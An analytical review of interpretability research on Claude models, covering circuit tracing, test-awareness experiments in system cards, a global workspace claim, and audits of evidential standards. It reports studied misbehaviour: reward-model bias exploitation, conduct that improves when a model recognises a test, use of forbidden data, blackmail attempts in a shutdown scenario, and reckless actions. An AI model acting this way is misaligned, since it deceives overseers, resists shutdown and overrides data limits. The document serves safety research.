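In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a method called circuit tracing, in which they formed hypotheses by studying a substitute for the model and then tested them on the model itself.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build the substitute. They train a large transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using a dictionary of features, which numbered 30 million for Haiku. To study one prompt, they copy the real model's attention patterns and add an error term wherever the dictionary's output differs from the real one. The influence of one feature on another is then the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight that is fixed for that prompt. The researchers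 use these influences to draw a graph of the features that led to the answer. They remove the weaker connections and group similar features by hand.

With the error terms, the substitute always gives the real model's output on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way. Without them, the largest dictionary for a smaller 18-layer model matched that model's next token on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore also intervene on the real model.

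In one example, Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas appeared to activate features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

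The Sacramento result is the best evidence because the hypothesis predicted which city should appear. The effects on other features are weaker evidence because the procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and treat effects on the model's output as the most important check. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels and groups to fit the results.

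A successful intervention can still give the wrong impression of which features matter most. The researchers also traced a model with the same kind of hidden objective as the one in Anthropic's blind audit. The model had learned to exploit reward-model biases, including one that favoured chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate", and steering against the features for reward-model biases changed the answer to "vegetables". In the graph, however, those features contributed only weakly to "Chocolate", and features for ordinary recipes contributed more.

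Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues describe several causes of failure:

- The graphs take the attention patterns as given. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(B)". It left out how the model had picked 1945 as the right year.
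- Error terms can hide the computation. One prompt disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.
- The graphs show only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature that others have switched off.
- The substitute drifts away from the real model. The same change has similar effects in both one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grow over the following layers.

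Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing wrong when tracing a model would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. If tracing revealed dangerous reasoning in a quarter of the cases where it was present and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would reduce a 20 per cent chance of such reasoning only to about 16 per cent. The real detection rate could be quite different, because the share of prompts that yield insight doesn't measure it.

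### Does Claude behave well because it recognises tests?

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card describing its abilities, risks and test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, often wrote that it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, couldn't rule out that this partly explained its low rates of deception. Behavioural tests alone can't show whether the model deceived less because it recognised that it was being tested.

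The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how Anthropic studied the model using dictionary features, interventions and behavioural tests. The company looked for features whose activity on honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, had increased during training. One of these features was labelled "fake or suspicious content".

Anthropic then suppressed such features while an automated auditor put the model through difficult scenarios. In one, the model had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "DO NOT USE". It normally left the data out, but with such a feature suppressed, it used the data while writing that this violated the policy. Suppressing representations of being tested broadly increased unethical behaviour, and settings in which the model mentioned tests less often tended to have more misconduct, though the trend was noisy. No setting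 produced more misconduct than the earlier models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed.

Finally, the researchers checked whether the features predicted behaviour without any intervention. They collected 10 responses to each of 100 honeypot prompts from an earlier snapshot of the model, because the final version mentioned being tested too often for a reliable analysis. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. Features can also react to what the model has just written, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only activations on the prompts, and the prediction became even weaker. The suppression results show that these features can restrain misconduct, but the features explain little of why the model misbehaves in one response and not another.

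Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested the same model with a different tool, the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that token now or later. They used a scenario in which an AI assistant reads in company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". They then deleted the directions for 28 tokens similar to "fake" and "fictional", including "simulation" and "mock", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

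| | Unmodified | Directions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that called the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| Responses that attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The method partly guarantees the result in the first row, because the researchers deleted directions that make the model output words like "fake". The second row is more informative. If the deletion had no effect, all 13 blackmail attempts would occur in the responses with the deletion only about once in 10,000 times, treating the responses as independent. In the other 93 per cent of responses with the deletion, the model still declined to blackmail, usually on ethical grounds.

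Two interventions that use different tools therefore support the claim that recognising a test makes Sonnet 4.5 less likely to misbehave. The lens doesn't depend on a trained dictionary, though it covers only concepts with one-token names. But both experiments remove directions from the activations, and both could be misleading if those directions do more than register a test. In the excerpt that Anthropic published from the data scenario, the unmodified model refused because of missing consent and legal risk and didn't mention a test. The "fake or suspicious content" feature may represent a general wariness that would also affect the model in real use. Anthropic similarly suggests that awareness of a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Researchers could investigate by suppressing the feature in scenarios the model shows no sign of doubting. If misconduct rose equally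 there, the feature would be doing more than recognising tests.

### Newer system cards

Anthropic has continued these experiments on later models. In Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misconduct, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, according to a passage of the system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests that the model might assist with misuse more often in deployment than in tests, or that it might recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, a habit that would also protect it in deployment. Mowshowitz comments that finding out which is right shouldn't be very difficult. He also reports that steering reduced the model's statements about being tested but, in some conditions, had little effect on awareness it didn't put into words.

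Anthropic used dictionary features differently for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, an automated system sampled transcripts from training, flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception were unusually active, then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for concerning behaviour. This helps researchers find bad episodes among many transcripts, but if the dictionary has no feature for some kind of misconduct, the relevant transcripts may never reach the filter. Agreement between the features and the filter therefore can't show how much both have missed.

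Some conclusions rest on only one kind of evidence. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. The actions alone can't show this awareness, so the claim depends on having labelled the internal representations correctly. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. This measures only what the model writes, and the Mythos 5 card warns that models don't always say so when they are aware of being tested.

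Anthropic has sometimes decided that a behavioural test isn't informative enough to report in full. It withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios from the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. The model had often mentioned being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised the scenarios when it didn't say so.

Different tools can also rely on the same evaluator. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, points out that most of the evaluators were models from the same family as the one under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some of the card's verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

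### The evidence for a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens to support a much broader claim. Global workspace theory in neuroscience holds that most brain processing is unconscious, and that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have a small set of representations that serve a similar function, and that a model can report these representations and use them for many tasks. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

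The lens is an average over 1,000 prompts of how a small change to an activation $h$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at that token and later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, rescaling the result, and multiplying it by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token. When Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" scores highly in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from a few of the directions used to score tokens. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

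| Kind of evidence | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | The model thinks about citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" is the top word at several layers |
| Swapping word directions | Change the unstated step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changes as predicted in 54% of cases in Haiku 4.5, and in 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Comparison with the rest of the activation | Swap only the part of a concept inside the J-space, or only the part outside | 61% and 28% of answers change as predicted |
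| Ablation | Delete the ten strongest word directions at each token | Two-step reasoning drops to near zero at the highest strength, while sentiment classification hardly changes |
| Analysis of weights | Measure how strongly the next MLP amplifies a direction | About 10 times in the middle layers for word directions, and about 1 for neurons' output directions |
| Training | Train Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted | A dishonesty score falls from 0.25 to 0.07, and deleting ethics-related word directions raises it to 0.22 |

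In the spider example, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. But the "ant" direction might already contain some of the answer "6". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number.

But every row of the table uses directions from the lens, so the rows are much less independent than they look. The lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's output, so it is unsurprising that changing them affects answers more than equally large changes elsewhere, or that later layers amplify them. Gurnee and colleagues concede that their definition makes some link with what the model reports inevitable.

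Two other results are harder to explain in this way. In the first, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the swap wasn't simply overpowering the model. The pattern held across eight passages.

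For the second result, the researchers first blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and measured the activations without using the lens. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it stayed near one country and then switched sharply to the other. The lens's readouts also start to carry lasting content at about that depth. This agreement supports the claim that something changes there, but a model could settle on one interpretation of a word without broadcasting it to many processes.

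Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch misconduct. Their experiments show that well-practised computations can bypass the J-space, and misaligned behaviour that training had strongly reinforced might do the same.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the workspace paper and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the brain theory that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the report was still being revised, partly in response to their questions. This kind of review can expose a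 missing control or an overstated conclusion, but it doesn't replicate the results.

Outsiders can apply the methods to models with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction of the lens on an open model, and Anthropic's paper points to more readouts on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. Ameisen and colleagues published code for viewing the graphs and guidance on training their dictionaries. In a study of toxicity probes, Palit and colleagues used similar dictionaries to trace features in Gemma-2-2B. Success on open models shows that a method works beyond Claude, but it can't confirm particular findings about Claude, because outsiders don't have its weights.

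Anthropic also decides which tools, scenarios and examples to publish. It reported that Sonnet 4.5 behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test. This is more credible than a reassuring report would be, because a company that sells a model has a reason to present it as safe. But researchers who build interpretability tools have a reason to report that the tools reveal something important. An outside group could check for both biases without receiving the weights if Anthropic let it choose new scenarios, suppressed the features for it and let it score the responses.

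## Audits of published claims and proposed standards of evidence

In 2026, two groups systematically read interpretability papers to check whether the papers claim more than their experiments support. Outsiders can do this even when they can't test a company's model. Other researchers have proposed rules for how much evidence a claim needs, and two of the proposals include a requirement called triangulation.

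### Unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow the idea of identification from economics. Evidence identifies a causal claim if it rules out the other explanations, which it usually does only under certain assumptions. For example, patching an attention head may change a model's answer. This supports the claim that the model normally gets its answer through that head only if the patch didn't activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as happens in the subspace patching illusion. Economists who claim that a policy had an effect normally state early in the paper what must be true for their method to measure it. Lin and Liu examine whether interpretability researchers do the same.

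One coder rated ten papers on four dimensions. Two more coders then independently rated 30 papers using the same rules. The table gives the ratings of the ten papers and the two coders' agreement on the 30, as a percentage and as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Dimension | Ten papers | Agreement on 30 papers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim in the abstract | 2 explicitly causal with no stated basis, 8 implicitly causal | 80% | 0.56 |
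| Statement of assumptions in the main text | 0 with a section for them, 6 partial, 4 none | 57% | 0.26 |
| Test that could have falsified the claim | 0 full, 3 partial, 7 none | 77% | 0.52 |
| Good score treated as causal support without separate assumptions | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 77% | 0.43 |

The last dimension covers, for example, papers that report how much of a behaviour a circuit reproduces and conclude that the circuit causes that behaviour. The two papers that distinguished scores from assumptions were both about how the methods fail.

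The coders found no section for assumptions in the 30 papers either, but this is almost no evidence that the papers lacked one, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Abstracts hardly ever mention the headings of later sections, so the coders would probably have found none even if many of the papers had one. The evidence on this point therefore comes from the ten papers, which Lin and Liu picked deliberately and one person read. Lin and Liu say they can't tell from this sample how common the problem is.

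The abstracts are a better source for the last dimension. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers treated a score as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the coders. Under the stricter rule, the count included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching have made its users more careful.

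### Wording that outruns the method

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, sorting both into three levels. Observational methods, such as probes and records of feature activity, support words like "predicts" or "is decodable from". Interventional methods, such as patching, ablation and steering, support "causally affects". They placed "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" at the top level, counterfactual, which requires evidence such as a proof that no other mechanism would suffice.

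Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5 per cent) were worded at a higher level than their method supported. For 23 of these the difference was two levels, typically because a paper had used a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" something. Papers on finding circuits had the highest average share of overstated claims (64 per cent) and papers on practical applications the lowest (35 per cent). The share was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement.

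The figure depends heavily on the coding rules. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read something, and the rules counted "may encode" as the same claim as "encodes". Reclassifying 12 claims that relied entirely on such conventions lowers the figure to 47 per cent. The main coder was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, which found a mismatch in only 41.9 per cent of the claims when it coded them again through an automated procedure.

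Six other language models coded every claim, and all seven agreed about whether there was a mismatch for just under half of the claims. Joshi and colleagues warn that even the models' agreement might come from having trained on the same research literature. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections for 16 per cent, mostly to the recorded location of the claim in the paper.

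The audit also does not account for triangulation, because its rules compare each claim with only the one method that directly supports it. Joshi and colleagues describe an unnamed paper that claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm that a network had learned. Under the rules, its wording counted as too strong, even though several methods had converged on the result and other groups had replicated it. The 53.5 per cent figure therefore measures loose wording, and Joshi and colleagues say nobody should cite it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

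The two audits seem to support each other, since both found causal language without matching evidence. But both rely mostly on abstracts, which supplied 135 of the 186 claims in the second audit, and both need a rule for what a word like "circuit" commits a researcher to. Someone who reads "the circuit" as a name for whatever the researchers found would reject much of both results. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes a check that depends less on wording, in which AI agents examine a paper's code and data as well as its text. This could reveal that an experiment doesn't produce the reported effect, which the other two audits could not have detected.

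### A rule for disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. If it does, it names the strategy that supports the claim.
3. The main text lists the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, the paper tests it, shows how the conclusions would change if it were false, or says what finding would count against it.
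5. The paper discusses what follows if the main assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu haven't tried listing assumptions in a new study, but they illustrate the idea with the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues would have had to state their assumptions that the circuit contains every route to the answer, that patching doesn't activate unused routes, and that their measure of success captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu criticise them for never engaging with Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel routes, which is unfair because Wang and colleagues published first. Wang and colleagues had also found that backup heads took over when they ablated the name movers, which is direct evidence about parallel routes. A list of assumptions would have helped readers see why that result mattered.

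Disclosing assumptions doesn't require a second method, but it can show whether two methods could be wrong for the same reason. Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching and three behind probing with ablation. Both lists include, under different names, the assumption that the measured behaviour reflects the property the researcher cares about. If a patching study and an ablation study use the same poor measure, both can mislead. This happened with induction heads, where several experiments relied on the same gap in prediction error between two token positions. Neither list includes the assumption that the prompts isolate the concept, which nearly every tool needs. Two studies could therefore disclose every listed assumption, appear to share only one, and still make the same mistake because they used the same flawed prompts.

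### Long's acceptance rule

Barez and colleagues note that researchers often call a circuit faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) adds a third condition, invariance, which requires the effects to hold when researchers change the language, script or style of the input but keep its meaning.

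Long's main example is translation into French, which often forces a translator to mark a person's gender. The behaviour score $M$ measures how strongly the model prefers an inclusive form, such as the pronoun "iel", to a masculine or feminine one, as a log-odds at the first point where the translation has to use one or the other. The source sentence may be in English, German or Spanish, and Long calls each language an environment. A search algorithm finds a candidate circuit for each environment. To patch between languages, the researchers then fit a map that converts activations from one language into the form that the circuit uses in another.

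The rule draws interventions at random from a mixture of four kinds. The researchers set the thresholds in advance.

| Test | Intervention | The circuit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the circuit | $M$ falls by at least $\tau_N$ |
| Sufficiency | Patch in the circuit's activations from a sentence that needs a different gender form | $M$ moves in the predicted direction by at least $\tau_S$, and the new activations are within a distance $\delta$ of the old ones |
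| Stability | Patch in its activations from a sentence with the same meaning in another language | $M$ changes by at most $\epsilon$ |
| Surface cues | Patch a different circuit, which tracks the language or script | $M$ changes by at most $\epsilon$ |

If $S_i$ is 1 when the circuit passes the $i$th test and 0 when it fails, the score is the share of tests passed:

$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i$$

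Long calculates this score overall and for each environment $e$, and accepts the mechanism only if the lowest score is high enough:

$$\min_e \hat{T}(e) \ge \eta$$

An excellent result in English can't make up for a failure in German. Long allows circuits in different languages to have different components, provided the circuits respond to the interventions in the same way.

The researchers run the same tests on placebo circuits, which are either random or trained to predict something irrelevant, and set $\eta$ so that only a small share of placebos would pass. Few of the studies in earlier sections had a null control like this.

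But the minimum applies to the environments, not to the four tests. Suppose each kind of test makes up a quarter of the mixture. A random circuit unrelated to the behaviour will pass the stability test, since swapping its activations changes nothing. It can easily pass the surface-cue test too, because that test alters a different circuit. It would then score 0.5. If most placebos scored about 0.5, calibration might put $\eta$ at 0.6. A circuit that failed every sufficiency test and passed all the others would score 0.75, and the rule would accept it even though Long describes sufficiency as a requirement. Applying the minimum to the tests as well would fix this.

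Random placebos may also be too easy to reject. The search algorithm picks circuits because they affect $M$, so these circuits will tend to pass more of the tests than random ones, even if the researchers have misunderstood what they do. Running the same search after shuffling the gender requirements among the sentences would give a stricter placebo.

Long calls the rule triangulation, but all four tests change activations and use the same score $M$, so they can all be wrong together. In the earlier example of the subspace patching illusion, activations are pairs $(a, b)$, and the false claim is that the model normally gets its answer from the diagonal. Deleting or patching the diagonal changes the answers, so the claim passes the tests of necessity and sufficiency. If the unused number $a$ tracks truth in every language, patching the diagonal between two true sentences in different languages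 changes nothing, so the claim passes the stability test too.

The surface-cue test alters a different circuit, so it can't expose the error. Long also limits how far a patch can move an activation, to keep activations realistic, but this doesn't help either. The patch along the diagonal moves $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, a distance of about 1.4, while patching the whole activation moves it to $(1, 0)$, a distance of 2. Since $(1, 0)$ is an ordinary state, a limit of 1.5 would allow the unrealistic patch and forbid the realistic one.

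Long's planned experiments cover versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Mistral 3 and a dedicated translation model, but the first version of the paper gives only expected outcomes, with no results. The nearest thing to a trial is the study of translation features in Gemma, in which only one of 22 candidates in each model had large effects in both directions under all language combinations. A strict rule of this kind can evidently reject many candidates, but without planted answers nobody knows how many of the rejected features mattered.

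Long acknowledges that more than one circuit might pass, so passing doesn't show that a mechanism is unique. The rule also depends on the sentences in different languages having the same meaning. If a language model checks this and makes the same mistakes as the model under study, it could miss differences in meaning.

### Mechanistic Validity's five levels

The website Mechanistic Validity proposes a way to grade claims about circuits and has assessed 13 published claims. Its taxonomy page dates from May 2026, and its main pages list no author.

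| Level | What a claim needs in addition to the level below | Claims that the case studies place there |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim, a testable prediction and a measurement | Dictionary features as units of computation, probing results, gender-bias circuits |
| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism affects the behaviour more than disrupting random components of the same size | The indirect object identification circuit, the board in Othello-GPT and five others |
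| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour, affects it more than other behaviours, and gives the same result under other conditions | None |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree | Induction heads |
| Validated within its scope | Researchers understand every component, have confirmed a new quantitative prediction and have tested where the claim stops holding | An algorithm for modular addition, and a theory of how networks pack many features into few dimensions, both in very small models |

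A claim's weakest kind of evidence determines its level, so strong evidence from interventions can't make up for unreliable measurements. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rejects single scores because two circuits with the same score can have different gaps in their evidence, a problem Long's score would have.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* comes closest of the proposals to requiring that methods fail independently. It requires at least two methods whose ways of failing don't overlap, and it counts two kinds of activation patching as replication rather than as separate methods. If someone later shows that the methods shared a hidden assumption, the claim drops back a level. All of Long's tests would probably count as one method under this rule. Researchers must also report how much the methods' circuits overlap, show that the mechanism appears beyond the prompts or model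 size where they found it, and make at least three testable predictions, two of them confirmed by different methods.

The site requires ontic independence, in Stegenga and Menon's terms. Two methods can rest on completely different assumptions and still go wrong on the same claims, just as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs. The fourth level does not require researchers to count such joint errors on known cases. However, researchers can apply the site's approach to a large model for which no known cases exist.

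The site also recommends Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix for detecting method bias. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* applies the matrix to circuits, to find any that may partly be artefacts of the method used to discover them. This test uses data, so it could catch an overlap between methods that comparing their assumptions would miss.

### How the site grades induction heads

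The *Case Study* on induction heads calls them the strongest mechanistic claim in the field. It lists six predictions and marks them all as confirmed, including that the heads copy the token they attend to, form during an abrupt change in training, and appear in several families of models.

But the same page says that nobody has reported a systematic comparison of several methods or directly tested for confounders. It calls the missing comparison a gap in reporting, not in the evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the fourth level, which requires researchers to report how far different procedures agree. *Verdict Tier 4* does give a figure in its example verdict, an overlap of 0.72 between the heads people found by hand and those an automated search found in GPT-2 small, but it cites no source for it. The example also counts ablation among the converging methods, but in the study that ablated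 the single best induction head in each of eight small models, the effect on copying was weak or undetectable in the GPT-2 family.

The page uses a multitrait-multimethod matrix to compare two ways of identifying induction heads, one based on weights and one on attention patterns, and reports that they agree. This is not a real test, because the matrix's second trait, "non-induction", is just the absence of induction. Campbell and Fiske's check needs a different trait that the measures might confuse with induction. Function-vector heads would be a good choice, because they also tend to score highly for induction.

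The site applies its own levels inconsistently, giving four of the 13 claims two different verdicts each. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* places induction heads at the third level and also names them the strongest candidate for the fourth. It puts two other circuits at the third level, one that completes a range of years and one that suppresses wrongly copied words, but the case studies put both at the second. It uses a circuit for completing Python documentation as its example of "underdetermined", a separate verdict for evidence that fits two explanations equally well, but the case studies put that circuit at the second level too. Other people applying the levels would probably disagree at least as often, and a study like Lin and Liu's, with several coders grading the same claims, would show how much they disagree.

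### Blind predictions and formal tests

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a three-stage procedure: predict, intervene and validate. The researcher first derives a prediction from the claimed mechanism, registers how to judge it before generating any test data, and tests it on models not used to develop the claim. In the second stage, the interventions include editing weights and fixing activations at chosen values. They need proper controls and a check on whether larger changes have larger effects. The last stage tests whether the claim holds on unfamiliar data.

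Registering a prediction in advance stops a researcher from adjusting the settings until a result appears, which matters because reasonable settings can give very different circuits. Predictions can also fail for different reasons than interventions do. For example, a patch that pushes a network into an unusual state can't make a prediction about unmodified models come true.

Even a blind prediction is weak evidence if a rival explanation predicts the same thing. Suppose a claim has a 20 per cent probability of being true, and its prediction would come true 90 per cent of the time if the claimed mechanism is right. If the prediction would also come true 80 per cent of the time when the mechanism is wrong, success raises the claim's probability only to 22 per cent. If that second figure is 10 per cent instead, success raises the probability to 69 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that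 someone could have thought of their test with an extra sentence about Mary without knowing the circuit, so it may have been closer to the first case, and registering it would not have changed that.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* describes formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is as small as possible. The paper applies these tests to six published circuits. The circuits hard-coded into a model fitted the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. The hard-coded circuits serve as positive controls, since they show that a correct circuit can pass. However, as with MIB's scores, passing doesn't show that the model normally uses the circuit.

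*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out axioms for a valid interpretation. The axioms are based on program analysis, where a simplified description of a program must approximate what the program does, and the descriptions of its parts must fit together. The researchers applied the axioms to an existing study and to a new model trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true at once.

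### Should a standard require several methods?

Using several methods takes time and computing, and how much testing a researcher needs depends on the claim. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) analyses the minimum testing needed to certify various claims about circuits. To certify that some circuit of a given size suffices for a behaviour, a researcher needs only one example of such a circuit, however it was found. A second method for discovering circuits would therefore not strengthen that claim.

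Showing that no smaller circuit suffices takes much more computation, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller circuit. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and there are more than $10^{27}$ ways to choose 25 of them. Finding one smaller circuit that suffices is enough to refute the claim. The number of tests needed to show that a circuit's score is above a threshold also grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true score and the threshold. If a circuit really keeps 87 per cent of a behaviour, showing that it keeps more than 85 per cent takes about 12 times as many tests as showing that it keeps more than 80. Requiring the same set of methods for every claim would therefore waste effort on modest claims and still not be enough for claims that a circuit is the only one or the smallest one.

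Another objection is that some of the evidence may be impossible to get for large models. Olsson and colleagues had ablation results only for small models, and outsiders can't intervene on Claude at all. Both claims that Mechanistic Validity calls validated concern very small models. The site says this level is rare because researchers would have to explain every component of a circuit, and circuits in real models have dozens.

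A standard can allow weaker claims. When a finding is labeled "causally suggestive," readers can see what evidence is missing and still use the finding where no more is needed. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about how precisely researchers have to identify a representation. Classifying inputs requires only a representation that separates the classes, while editing one piece of knowledge requires finding the individual elements that hold it. On this view, researchers should decide how much evidence they need based on how the result will be used. A company that relies on an interpretability finding to call a model safe would need far more evidence than a researcher looking for ideas.

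Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative, pragmatic interpretability, in 2025. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should pick measurable tasks on which success would be progress towards an ultimate goal, and judge methods by how well they do on those tasks. A company that wants to catch harmful requests, for example, could test a probe on labelled requests, count its misses and false alarms, and compare it with a simple filter. It wouldn't need to show that the probe's direction is the model's own representation of harm. According to Long, the proposal also favours the simplest method that works.

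The pragmatic approach has a lot in its favour. Researchers validate a method by counting its errors on labelled cases. Internal scores have a poorer record, since dictionaries held near random directions did almost as well as normal ones on several of them. AxBench had to score every method on the same tasks to show that simpler methods beat dictionary features at detection and steering. The pragmatic approach also seems to encourage modest claims. Joshi and colleagues found the smallest mismatch between wording and method in applied papers, and one of their two examples of careful wording is a paper on probes for monitoring a deployed system.

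Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail at the real goal. They cite evidence that probes built on sparse autoencoders fail when the data change. They argue that the training data did not determine which features would carry over to new data, and that researchers could have predicted the failure if they had stated their assumptions.

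A pragmatist could respond by adding the changed data to the test. This works for any change that researchers can foresee and collect labelled examples of. It works less well for changes nobody has thought of, which can have large effects. In tests on planted behaviours, activation oracles found the same quirks much less often in models that had learned them from another model's outputs than in directly trained models. A team that had tested only the directly trained models would have greatly overestimated how well the oracles work on the others.

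Researchers can't build the task for some questions. To measure how well a tool predicts what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does when it doesn't recognise a test, they would need labelled examples of its behaviour in those conditions, which a test can't easily supply. Anthropic tried to get indirect evidence instead by suppressing features. In such cases the pragmatic check isn't available, and researchers have only imperfect methods.

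Long argues that the two approaches are compatible because the score $\hat{T}$ can serve as a measurable task. A claim can fail under either approach, but a high $\hat{T}$ would show only that a circuit responds to interventions as predicted. A pragmatist would still want to know whether that helps catch harmful requests or correct a model's mistakes.

Lin and Liu consider similar objections to their disclosure rule. One is that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the standards of causal science. They reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language, so an engineer who reports how well a probe performs can ignore it. Another is that formal standards are premature. They reply that the rule only requires researchers to write down assumptions they already depend on whenever they intervene.

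Lin and Liu also accept that authors might paste in standard paragraphs without thinking, and suggest that reviewers learn to tell real tests from formalities. This risk is serious, especially because they supply templates for authors to copy. Their fourth requirement is the best protection against it, but it only requires authors to state what finding would count against an assumption. A requirement to run at least one test that could have gone against them would be harder to satisfy with a template.
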